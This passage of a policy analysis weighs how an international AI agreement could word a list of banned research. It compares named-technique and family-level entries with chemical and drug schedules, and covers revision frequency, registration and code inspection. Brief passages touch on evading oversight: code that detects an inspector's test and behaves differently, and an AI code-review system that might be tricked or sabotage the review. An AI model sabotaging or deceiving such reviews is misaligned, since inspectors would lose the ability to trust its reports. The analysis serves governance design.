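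Even a well-worded entry might not have kept the knowledge from spreading. Anyone who trains a somewhat smaller model on more text, for whatever reason, can see that it does better. Every developer has to choose a model's size, just as they choose a learning rate, so an inspector could hardly call that choice research.

A cap on computation might have worked better than a list entry. Barnett estimates that the Chinchilla experiments used about 10²³ FLOP, far more than training the full-size GPT-2 did. But smaller experiments might have been enough. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced the error in the 2020 rule to the small models used to derive it, parameters left out of the count, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of each run. Someone could have noticed the last two without a very large amount of computation.

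The result also matters much less under a strict cap. By the same formulas, the better division saves a factor of 3.4 at 10²² FLOP, the November draft's threshold for checking training methods. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, slightly more than Karpathy's GPT-2 run, it saves about 1%. If governments could hold all training to that level, they would not need to forbid this research, so which entries are most valuable depends on the cap.

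### How far to trust the scores

The weights are much less certain than the counts. The largest run in the scaling experiments, at 40 tokens per parameter, took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by a factor of about 65,000 in compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also note that LSTMs might scale better with more tuning, which would reduce the transformer's share.

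Ho and colleagues used a statistical model of published results and got a very different figure for the transformer. They estimated its gain at 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That is about 20% of the logarithmic progress they measured, against 72% in the other study. They put Chinchilla's gain at a factor of 2 to 4, close to the other study's 3.7. This is not independent confirmation, because both teams calculated the gain from DeepMind's scaling law.

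Data could change the ranking. Gundlach and colleagues left it out of their total because they found existing estimates too uncertain. They cite a 2024 paper that found most older web datasets within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency but claimed a factor of 10 for its own new dataset. Barnett credits the same paper with finishing training on high-quality text, the only data innovation in his catalogue after 2019. If the factor of 10 is right, an entry for data curation may matter more than Chinchilla, even though it scores only 1 out of 26.

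*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 article by Patel and Han, compares the step from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, with the step from a 2019 dataset of about 9 billion tokens to a much larger and better-filtered one from 2025. On what Patel and Han call a naive interpretation, better data engineering accounts for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024. Much of this work consists of small decisions about what data to keep. Developers rarely publish these decisions as separate innovations, so a catalogue built from citations will tend to undercount them.

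The catalogue also leaves out post-training and inference. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that put progress at about 3 times a year for pre-training and between 3.5 and 10 times a year overall. If these estimates are comparable, pre-training accounts for between about half and nearly nine tenths of progress on a logarithmic scale. The omissions include the move to reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this move was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, more than twice the gain from Chinchilla.

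Two open models are also a small and somewhat unrepresentative sample. Barnett could not see what OpenAI, Google or Anthropic use privately. Developers also tend to cite themselves, and DeepSeek invented 5 of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3. Two techniques appear twice, once in their original form and once in DeepSeek's own version or test. The choice of models also explains the poor score for optimizers. According to *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Muon was beginning to displace AdamW, but this happened after both models were finished. Including Kimi K2 in the catalogue would give "optimizers" a second hit and, if "second-order" is read loosely, give the narrow entry its first.

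Hindsight probably makes several of the scores too high. The book's seven examples date from 2025, when all 36 innovations were public, so the score of 19 out of 26 is weak evidence of what anyone could have foreseen in 2019. Somebody who followed the field then would probably have thought of architectures, optimizers and ways of dividing training among chips, since researchers were busy with all three. Those three entries cover 13 of the next 26 innovations, and 7 of the 14 after 2022. Half is a more believable estimate, but this shorter list also comes from people who know which innovations came later. For a cleaner test, several drafters could write entries now, and somebody else could score them in three years against the innovations in the best open models at that time.

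## Entries that name a family by a shared feature

A drafter who cannot predict the next technique may still be able to describe the family it will belong to. In the invented example, the family-level entry was the best choice across a wide range of assumptions about how bad it is to miss a project. People who write lists of chemical weapons and illegal drugs have long used such entries, because a small change to a molecule can take it off a list of named substances without making it less harmful.

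### The chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any chemical to harm people or animals through its toxicity. Its *Annex on Chemicals* also contains three lists, called schedules, which determine what member states must declare and what the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects. Some entries name one substance, while others describe a family by giving the core of a molecule and the groups of atoms it may carry. Where an entry lists several groups in parentheses, the annex treats every possible combination of them as listed.

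An entry of this kind covers an enormous number of chemicals at once. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, puts the coverage of two families adopted in 2019 at about 300 billion molecules, without counting some kinds of variation. The estimate assumes a core with four variable positions. Two of them can each take 880 forms. The other two can each take 879, but swapping them makes no difference, so they give 879 × 880 ÷ 2 = 386,760 pairs:

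880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10¹¹

By comparison, the OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) contains 2,236 chemicals that states had declared under all three schedules by the end of 2023.

Both families belong to the novichoks, a class of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) says these governments kept novichoks out of the negotiations to protect intelligence sources and to avoid publicizing a new class of weapon. A former Soviet chemist published the structures in 2009, but the schedules still did not change.

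In March 2018 attackers used a novichok against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. That October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding the two families to Schedule 1(A), and the OPCW's Executive Council recommended the change in January 2019. Russia then objected, so the decision passed to a conference of all member states, which approved the change on 27 November 2019 (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). It took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack and eleven years after the structures became public.

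The negotiators had also disagreed about how broadly to word the entries. Russia proposed narrower versions of the two families, which allowed only the smallest groups at each position and covered seven molecules in total. Critics of the broad version, including Russia, said that it might include substances of fairly low toxicity and that two families might not be enough. The conference adopted the broad version and some further Russian entries, one of which names a single substance.

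In August 2020, about ten weeks after the change took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a novichok that was not on any schedule. Kelle reports that this novichok shared structural elements with one of the new families and with the substance in the single-substance entry. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz had recommended widening the single-substance entry to its whole family and adding a related family.

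The poisoning was illegal anyway, because the convention's general ban does not depend on the schedules. A gap in the schedules affects only declarations and inspections. But if a list of prohibited research were the whole prohibition, any research missing from it would be legal.

Family entries reduce the secrecy problem that kept novichoks off the schedules in 1993. A chemist can't tell from an entry covering 300 billion molecules which of them makes a good weapon, but can still learn roughly where to look.

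### Named drugs, classes and "analogues"

Drug laws contain entries at every level of detail. China at first banned variants of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, one at a time. It banned six in 2015 and another 25 by 2019, according to TalkingDrugs' *Playing Whack-a-Mole*. In 2019 China banned the whole class.

The United States temporarily banned fentanyl-related substances as a class in February 2018. Its earlier orders had named particular substances, whereas the new one covered thousands by their structure, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). US Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made the class ban permanent. The Act defines the class by listing five kinds of change to fentanyl's structure. The government may publish a list of substances that fit the definition, but a substance missing from that list is still illegal if it fits, according to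 the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*.

Analogue laws define a family by its similarity to known drugs instead of specifying a shared structure. The US Federal Analogue Act of 1986 covers substances whose structure is "substantially similar" to that of a strictly controlled drug and which have, or are meant to have, a similar effect, if the seller intends people to consume them. In 1992 a federal court in Colorado threw out a prosecution because chemists disagreed about whether the substance was similar enough. A law like this can cover a new drug that nobody foresaw, but people may only learn in court whether it does. An entry for "any method substantially similar to Muon" would have the same weakness.

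### What appeared on the market afterwards

The United Kingdom has relied on class definitions to control synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the effects of cannabis. The UK government's *Circular 009/2019* (2019) describes three rounds of control, in 2009, 2013 and 2016. The government introduced each of the later two in response to products that fell outside the earlier definitions.

The 2016 definition divides a reference compound into four parts and lists replacements for each. Including the original, the first part has 11 options, the second 8, the third 6 and the fourth 19, which gives 11 × 8 × 6 × 19 = 10,032 combinations. Several of the options are themselves families, so the actual number is far larger.

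China's class ban on synthetic cannabinoids took effect in July 2021 and covered seven core structures. *Identification of AD-18, 5F-MDA-19, and pentyl MDA-19 in seized materials* (2021) reports three compounds outside the ban's definitions, which chemists found in seized powders and e-cigarette liquids within months. In incomplete data for 2021, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime lists seven synthetic cannabinoids new to East and Southeast Asia. Four of them were OXIZIDs, a group with a different core from the seven in the ban. The ban may have spread OXIZIDs without causing their invention, since hair samples from nightclub-goers in New York suggest that some people had taken one before the ban took effect.

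The evidence on fentanyl is harder to interpret. A table in the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* shows two federal trafficking cases involving the newly banned class in fiscal year 2019 and one in 2020. Cases involving fentanyl itself numbered 895 and 1,023 in those years, and 3,639 by 2024. The class ban may have stopped new variants from appearing, or traffickers may have preferred fentanyl. Meanwhile, another family of opioids, the nitazenes, has begun to spread. China Services Info's *China clamps down on nitazene-related substances* reports that China first controlled some nitazenes by name, then banned the whole class from July 2025 after detecting substitutes.

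Class bans therefore meant that governments no longer had to ban variants one at a time, but manufacturers could still switch to another chemical core. The UK's definitions came three to four years apart, compared with two months between China's additions to its list of named fentanyls. Part of that difference reflects how quickly each government legislates, so it is only a rough guide to how long a family-level entry lasts.

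### What the definitions cost medical researchers

The UK definition also covered many compounds that do not act like cannabis. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), which advises UK ministers, admitted in its *Further advice on the third generation synthetic cannabinoids* (2016) that its draft had unintentionally covered zafirlukast, an asthma medicine, and two drugs already under stricter control. The law then exempted twelve substances by name, including the cholesterol drug atorvastatin and the blood pressure drug losartan.

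Exemptions by name protect medicines that already exist, but not the compounds researchers are still testing. In the ACMD's *Considerations of barriers to research* (2021), pharmaceutical companies said the definition had increased the number of controlled compounds in their collections between 8.5-fold and 150-fold. Much of this overreach came from one phrase, which extended the definition to compounds with almost any additional group of atoms. In 2019 the government replaced the phrase with a short list of groups and left the four lists of replacements unchanged. The number of affected compounds fell by up to 60% to 91%, depending on the company. After a 150-fold rise and a 91% fall, a collection would still contain 13.5 times as many controlled compounds as it did before the definition.

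Only three pharmaceutical companies and nine universities answered these questions, so the figures may not be representative. University researchers said that a licence took about a year to obtain, a third of a typical three-year grant, and was valid for only one building. Only one of the nine universities had software to check whether a compound fell under the definition. Some companies were moving the work abroad.

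The ACMD considered exempting compounds that tests had shown to lack the drug's effect. It rejected this because the exemption would be hard to define in law and the rules had to stay simple. It also rejected going back to listing substances by name, because the list would not cover new ones. Instead it recommended lighter rules for research organizations, which in most cases would not need a licence for amounts up to 100 milligrams. That suits drug law, which is aimed at dealers and users, but a ban on AI research is aimed at research organizations and could hardly exempt them as a group.

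American researchers face a similar problem. According to NIDA's *The Overdose Crisis*, testimony from the US drug research institute, most fentanyl-related substances are in the strictest schedule, while fentanyl itself, which has medical uses, is one level below. A harmless or even useful variant can therefore be harder to study than fentanyl. The audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 2021) lists options for the class ban, including a faster way to release substances that turn out to have no potential for abuse.

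### A family of optimizers

A similar entry for optimizers could read "update rules that apply a non-diagonal transformation to the gradient of a neural network's weights". Weights are parameters that multiply the numbers passing through the network. A non-diagonal transformation makes the change in a weight depend on the gradients of other weights as well as its own, whereas a diagonal one, such as Adam's, only rescales each weight's own gradient.

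The entry clearly covers SOAP because SOAP rotates the gradient. It also covers Muon in substance, but Muon transforms a running sum of past gradients, so the entry should include the words "or a sum or average of past gradients". Readers then don't have to decide whether Muon is second-order or whether its resemblance to Shampoo matters.

The entry also covers harmless work. Engineers have trained small networks since the 1990s with the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which multiplies the gradient by a full matrix. A hydrologist who improved the method for a 50-weight network that predicts river levels would be breaking the law.

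A developer could escape by moving the matrix out of the optimizer. Suppose the program stores a block of weights W as a product, W = T × V, where T is a fixed matrix, and trains V by ordinary gradient descent. If G is the gradient for W, the gradient for V is TᵀG, so

new V = old V − η × TᵀG

Multiplying both sides by T shows what happens to W:

new W = old W − η × TTᵀ × G

If T is [[1, 0], [1, 1]], then TTᵀ is [[1, 1], [1, 2]], which is not diagonal. If V is multiplied on both sides by suitable matrices that are recalculated at every step, the result is exactly Shampoo, even though the program's optimizer is plain gradient descent. Researchers at DeepMind published a method based on this idea in 2015, so the loophole is not just theoretical.

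A drafter could close the gap by covering any training procedure with a non-diagonal effect on the weights that the model uses. But that wording would also cover low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to adapt a finished model to a particular job using few computing resources. LoRA stores the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables, and gradient descent on the thin tables mixes the gradients of the large table. A hospital that used LoRA to adapt a model to its patient records would be using a restricted type of method.

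### A family of sequence layers

For architectures, an entry could read "sequence layers whose compute grows more slowly than the square of the input length". A sequence layer is a part of a network that passes information between tokens. The entry covers Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, whose compute grows in proportion to input length, so readers can apply it without settling the dispute over whether Mamba-2 is a form of attention.

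But the compute that LSTMs and convolutions need also grows in proportion to sequence length. The entry would therefore cover a team that improved an LSTM for spotting irregular heartbeats. It covers nearly every sequence layer except ordinary attention, including some that researchers used decades before the transformer.

The sparse attention in DeepSeek-V3.2, released in 2025, escapes an entry that covers attention whose compute grows more slowly than the square of the text's length. A small component that uses little compute compares each token with all the earlier ones and picks the 2,048 most relevant, and only those go through full attention. For a text of 128,000 tokens, this reduces the number of full comparisons about 31-fold. But the number of comparisons the small component makes still grows with the square of the length, so on a literal reading the layer's compute does too.

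"Cost" is also ambiguous. The number of operations in FlashAttention grows with the square of the sequence length, but its memory use grows linearly, so the entry covers it only if "cost" means memory.

| Entry | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-diagonal update rules | SOAP | Covered |
| Non-diagonal update rules | Muon | Covered, with the added words |
| Non-diagonal update rules | Levenberg–Marquardt for river levels | Covered, though harmless |
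| Non-diagonal update rules | Gradient descent on V, where W = T × V | Escapes |
| Sequence layers cheaper than the square | Mamba-2 | Covered |
| Sequence layers cheaper than the square | Gated DeltaNet | Covered |
| Sequence layers cheaper than the square | LSTM for heartbeats | Covered, though harmless |
| Sequence layers cheaper than the square | Sparse attention in DeepSeek-V3.2 | Escapes |

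Chemical lists suggest another way to write the second entry, with a fixed core and a variable part. The core could be the rule

new memory = A × (old memory) + key × value

where the network calculates A from the layer's input alone. If A is 1, this is linear attention. If A is a number between 0 and 1, it is Mamba-2. If A is a matrix that also removes what the memory already holds under the current key, it is Gated DeltaNet. An LSTM's f, which does the work of A, depends on the network's previous output too, so the heartbeat project would be legal.

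This version resembles the chemical families most closely, and it overreaches much less than the entry about cost. But it has more leakage, because it leaves out every kind of sparse attention. As with synthetic cannabinoids, researchers would have an incentive to look for a different core.

### Where the chemical analogy fails

A chemical can have many names, but its structure can settle whether it belongs to a listed family. American University describes a program that translates chemical names into structures and checks them against lists of controlled substances and families. The check is not easy for universities without such software, and Kelle notes that officials who are not chemists may find it impractical, even when the structure would settle the question.

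Algorithms have no comparable standard form. A programmer can put the same update in the optimizer or in the way the program stores its weights, and can write Mamba-2 as attention or as recurrence. No software could translate every program into one standard form, because mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can decide whether two programs give the same output for every input.

A shared feature is also a weaker guide to effect among optimizers than among synthetic cannabinoids. The UK's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs says that small changes to a synthetic cannabinoid can produce a vast number of chemicals with similar effects, which is why a family entry works for them. Among optimizers, Sophia has a diagonal preconditioner like Adam's but no significant benefit, while SOAP and Muon have quite different formulas and similar benefits. The difference is one of degree,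 since the UK definition of synthetic cannabinoids also covered many inactive compounds.

The most important difference is in legitimate uses. The OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful uses for novichoks, so chemists lose little from an entry that covers 300 billion related molecules. By contrast, a family of optimizers has peaceful uses wherever people train neural networks. The hydrologist and a developer of language models might run the same file. The UK's experience with pharmaceutical collections is therefore a better guide to the likely overreach than the novichok entries.

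Rules on chemicals can also depend on quantity. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year of the most strictly controlled chemicals for research or medicine do not have to declare them. A similar threshold would not work for a published algorithm, because anybody can copy it.

### Testing a method by running it

Defenders of entries based on mathematical form can reply that an inspector only has to run the code, as with the narrower entry on UVᵀ. To check for a non-diagonal update rule, the inspector could set four weights to zero and give an optimizer with no history the gradient [[1, 1], [1, 0]]. Gradient descent and Adam leave the fourth weight at zero because its own gradient is zero. Muon's exact formula subtracts η times [[0.45, 0.89], [0.89, −0.45]], so the fourth weight moves.

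A simpler test, which changes one number in the gradient and checks whether the steps for other weights change, would wrongly flag ordinary AdamW. Most developers use gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient when it gets too large, so changing one number can change the steps for other weights.

An inspector could also measure how a sequence layer's number of operations grows with the length of the text. When the length doubles, the number quadruples if it grows with the square of the length, and doubles if it grows in proportion to length. But an attention layer also does some work on each token separately, and that work only doubles. In GPT-2 small, going from 512 to 1,024 tokens multiplies the layer's operations by only about 2.5, so ordinary attention would look like a forbidden method in a test on short texts. At 100,000 tokens, the factor is almost exactly 4.

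The entry should therefore state the input lengths, for example "sequence layers whose operations less than triple when the input grows from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens". This wording names an effect, but an inspector can measure it in minutes on an untrained layer, which isn't possible with an effect on capability.

Running the code answers the objection about equivalent forms fairly well, if the inspector tests the right part of the program. In the example with T and V, an inspector who tests only the optimizer will find plain gradient descent, but one who tests the change in W will find a non-diagonal rule. A dishonest developer could also write a program that recognizes the test and behaves differently during it, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. Replaying steps from a real training run would make that harder.

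The test doesn't work for ideas that nobody has programmed yet, such as a derivation in a notebook or a paper. It also can't distinguish the hydrologist from the developer of language models, because their code gives the same results. To distinguish them, the entry would have to mention something outside the update rule, such as the type of model or the size of the training run.

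## Combining levels and revising the list

A description of a family of techniques lasts longer than the name of one technique, but people can get around it too, as manufacturers did with the OXIZIDs. The technical body can then add the new technique to the list. How narrow an entry can safely be therefore depends partly on how often the body updates the list.

### How long an entry stays out of date

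Suppose successors to a listed technique appear at random, on average r times a year, and the technical body revises the list every T years. The entry is out of date from the moment a successor appears until the next revision. The chance that no successor has appeared t years after a revision is e^(−rt), so the chance that the entry is out of date by then is 1 − e^(−rt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the expected share of time that the entry is out of date:

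share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT)

The rates in the table are illustrative. An r of 0.5 means one successor every two years on average.

| Time between revisions | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| 1 year | 5% | 21% | 57% |
| 3 months | 1% | 6% | 21% |

Only the product of r and T matters, so if successors appear twice as often, the body has to revise the list twice as often to get the same result. To keep an entry up to date 90% of the time, the body would need to revise it about every two years if r is 0.1, every five months if r is 0.5, and every five or six weeks if r is 2. Broader entries have a lower r, so drafters who expect slow revisions should choose broader entries.

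Nobody seems to have measured r for machine learning techniques. The UK issued its definitions of synthetic cannabinoids three to four years apart, and the new products appeared before the government acted, which suggests an r of at least 0.3 for that family.

The formula assumes that developers adopt a successor immediately. They adopted Muon slowly, though, and such delays help the technical body. If adoption takes six months and the body lists the successor at the next yearly revision, the 21% in the table falls to about 6%. The formula also assumes that every revision fully repairs the entry. If the body misses the successor half the time, perhaps because a company keeps it secret, the 21% rises to about 44%. Successors may not arrive at random either, because a new ban gives researchers a reason to look for a substitute straight away.

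Criminal penalties would greatly reduce r if they cut research as sharply as Scher guesses. But they deter only the research that a list covers, and a narrow entry leaves the search for a successor legal.

A revision also can't undo a discovery. If r is 0.5, about five successors appear in ten years, however often the body meets. If each reduces the computation needed by a factor of 1.3, as Muon and SOAP did on small models, together they reduce it by a factor of 3.7. More frequent revisions only shorten the time in which researchers can legally improve each successor.

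### Research by AI systems

AI systems that do research would probably raise r, because they could search for legal alternatives faster than people can. Developers' figures suggest that this may have begun. Anthropic, for example, reported in September that its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). The company measured this itself, and the figure depends heavily on what counts as leading.

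METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal data and staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to using AI in research. Staff mostly used the models as assistants, and in informal polls some employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is a good reason not to rely on researchers' own impressions.

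The 1.9 figure is also uncertain. METR used Anthropic's own index, which may exaggerate progress because it consists of tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". A detailed public list of banned techniques would carry a similar risk.

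If r rose by the same factor, from 0.5 to 0.95, an entry revised yearly would be out of date 35% of the time instead of 21%. The body would have to meet about every six months to get back to 21%. This is only a rough guide, because METR measured how fast models improve, while r is the rate at which new methods replace listed ones.

The increase may not continue. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability on an index of benchmark scores. They find that for progress to keep speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared. This estimate relies on reported gains in engineers' productivity, so it too depends partly on what developers say about themselves. Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure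 has been rising, but they also note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing computing power.

An agreement would stop that growth and forbid training more capable models. Existing models could still do research, so r might settle at a higher level, but it would be less likely to keep rising.

AI probably won't speed up all research equally. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boost where results take few resources to check, as with software that makes inference faster, and a smaller one for architectures. Some of these gains are limited, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. A list might therefore need broader entries or more frequent revisions for inference and chip software than for architectures. But missing a single architecture can do far more damage, as the transformer shows.

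### Who can change the list

Under the November draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can change the research categories, but the United States and China can each veto any change. They are the first two members of the Executive Council, which supervises the body. A Research Controls division, to which every member state sends a representative, answers researchers' questions about the boundaries and moves research between the monitored and banned categories.

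If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can change the boundaries immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, which requires both countries to agree. The Council also holds a review conference every three years, though Scher and colleagues say this interval may have to be shorter. If the list changed only at those conferences, an entry with r = 0.5 would be out of date about half the time.

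The draft is slightly unclear about ordinary changes. Articles III and XIV both list the articles whose technical details the body may change, and both omit Article VIII, on research. Article VIII itself gives the body this power, so the omission is probably an oversight, but a state that wanted to delay a change could exploit it.

A state might also veto a change because its own companies use the new method. If no revision passes for five years, an entry with r at 0.5 has a 92% chance of being out of date by the end, compared with 39% if r is 0.1. A broad entry would still cover most of its intended targets, but nobody could correct its mistakes. The hydrologist who trains small networks to predict river levels would have to wait five years for an exemption.

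Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement. This works for broad entries, but a narrow entry becomes weaker over time if it isn't revised, so a state that wants a weaker ban only has to block revisions.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers limits on computation that expire on a fixed date unless the signatories vote to extend them. Such limits are simple and have precedents, but developers can prepare for the expiry date and lobby against renewal. If entries on a research list expired in this way and renewal needed consensus, one signatory could end a ban by vetoing its renewal. Replacing an expired ban with a duty to report the research might work better. The hydrologist could then go back to work, and officials would still know who was developing optimizers.

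### Monitoring a field and banning a family

The same idea can apply to the whole list from the start. Under the November draft, states must make controlled (monitored) research available to the Research Controls division, but the draft doesn't say how detailed the entries for controlled or prohibited research should be. A mixed list would use field-level entries for controlled research, such as "training methods for neural networks", and family-level or technique-level entries for prohibited research.

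Monitoring the field makes the narrow ban easier to maintain, because the division can learn about a successor before anyone publishes it and ban it without waiting for the next scheduled revision. If the division bans each successor a month after it appears, the entry is out of date about 4% of the time when r is 0.5 and 14% when r is 2, compared with 21% and 57% under yearly revisions. The division may also be able to keep the successor from spreading, which a later revision cannot do.

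Suppose a doctoral student wants to test her new variant of Adam on GPT-2 small. The variant sets a separate decay rate for each parameter's past gradients. The list bans non-diagonal update rules for networks that generate text, and it controls all other research on training methods for neural networks.

1. She registers her plan and code. The division's software runs the code on a small test gradient and finds that each weight's step depends only on that weight's own gradient. The project is therefore controlled but legal.
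2. She trains the model. The run is far too small to need approval, and her eight A100 chips are too few to have to be in a monitored facility.
3. The optimizer reaches the old score with two thirds of the computation, a gain of 1.5. She sends her paper to the division before publishing it, as Scher proposes for controlled research.
4. The division thinks that the gain might hold in larger runs. If the head of the technical body sees a security risk, an emergency change can ban the method that day, and the student must then stop work and may not publish or teach it.
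5. Within 30 days, the United States and China either both approve the ban or let it lapse. If it lapses, her work is controlled again. The November draft forbids publication only for prohibited research, so unless the states add a rule of their own, she can release the paper.

The narrow ban alone would probably have left officials to learn about the optimizer from the published paper, while a ban on the whole field would have prevented the researcher from running the experiment.

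She might also discover halfway through that the method works better if it mixes the gradients of different weights, which would make it illegal. Article IX, in both *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the November draft, requires each state to provide a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. Neither version exempts the person who reports one from punishment, so she would have a reason to delete the file and say nothing.

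### What the mixed list costs

In the invented example, the field entry covered 600 projects and the family entry 100. If the family lies inside the field, a mixed list bans 100 projects and monitors 500, of which 494 are harmless and 6 advance capabilities. Suppose monitoring a harmless project costs 5% as much as blocking it, and officials stop 3 of the 6 capability-advancing ones. With k again as the weight on a missed project, the total cost is

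58 + 0.05 × 494 + 5k ≈ 83 + 5k

The mixed list is then the best choice for any k between about 8 and 156. Previously, family entries were the best choice in one part of that range and field entries in the other, with the switch at 82.

This result depends on monitoring being a small burden on research. UK university researchers lost roughly a third of a grant period waiting for a drug licence. If monitoring likewise imposed a third of the burden of a ban, the mixed list would be best only for k between about 55 and 110.

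Most of the burden would fall on people whose work is harmless. The student might spend an afternoon registering, and the hydrologist and a hospital team improving a model for X-rays would have to register too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. If each attendee submitted two plans a year and software settled 90% of them, officials would still have to judge 14,000. Large companies could hire staff for the paperwork, but a small university might give up the research.

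A narrow ban inside a legal field creates many projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. Both drafts suggest placing permanent auditors in organizations with such projects. They also suggest monitoring the employment of researchers in neighbouring areas, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests monitoring their whereabouts too.

Registration would also collect the most promising new ideas in one place. Every member state has a representative in the Research Controls division, and the November draft requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives. The student's optimizer would so reach the two governments best able to use it secretly. A state that feared this might quietly advise its own researchers not to register. The division could reduce the risk by having software review most plans without passing on the details,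 but people would still have to examine any that looked important.

Frequent revisions also cause problems. If the list changes every three months, a student on a four-year doctorate has to follow 16 versions of it, and any of them might ban her topic. Letting registered projects finish would be fairer to her, but it would allow work on a method to continue after officials had decided it was dangerous.

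### What an inspector can check

The level of an entry also affects how an inspector can check it.

| Entry | How an inspector could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All new AI training | Power draw and memory use of monitored chips | Small clusters are not monitored |
| Training methods for neural networks | Research plans, code and interviews | Routine engineering can look like research |
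| Non-diagonal update rules | Running the code on test gradients | The idea may not be in code yet |
| Muon | Comparing the code with a reference version | Small changes may make it a different method |

The AI code review that Scher proposes would suit a controlled field. The reviewing system would need information about existing training algorithms to flag a "novel training algorithm", but not a description of every banned one. It could report only what it flags and keep the rest of a company's code private. Inspectors would have to make sure that the review covered all the code every time, and that the reviewing system was competent, hard to trick and not sabotaging the process.

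Even a good review system would raise many false alarms, because few projects would break the rules. Suppose 10 of 10,000 projects are illegal, and the system flags 90% of those and 1% of the others. It then flags 9 illegal projects and about 100 legal ones, so people would have to check every flagged case before anyone was punished.

Code review works only on code that inspectors can see. The November draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. However an entry is worded, inspectors can't find experiments on those clusters by monitoring chips, so they have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence and written records.

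Informants are more useful when the rule is simple. A colleague may notice that somebody is secretly testing optimizers but not know whether the update rule is diagonal, and so have nothing definite to report under a narrow ban with no monitoring. The mixed list makes failing to register the experiment an offence whatever the method. Scher similarly notes that if banned research happens under a registration system, either officials misclassified the plan or somebody bypassed the process, and bypassing it is itself a flagrant violation.

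Inspectors may still catch a method tested in secret if the developer later uses it on a large monitored cluster, where they review the training code. The November draft also lets the technical body test new models trained within the limits. An unexplained jump in capability would suggest that something was missing from the list, but it wouldn't show which technique was responsible.

When AI systems do the research, companies could use classifiers to look for it in what the systems read and write. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the uses companies already screen for, but much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covers every relevant chip. A classifier could probably recognize work on training methods more reliably than work on one family of optimizers, but it would also flag the hydrologist's work.

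Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A secret project today needs both chips and human experts, and the experts may reveal it. Once AI systems can do the work themselves, a secret project will need only chips, and inspectors will lose the witnesses who make a broad, simple rule easier to enforce.
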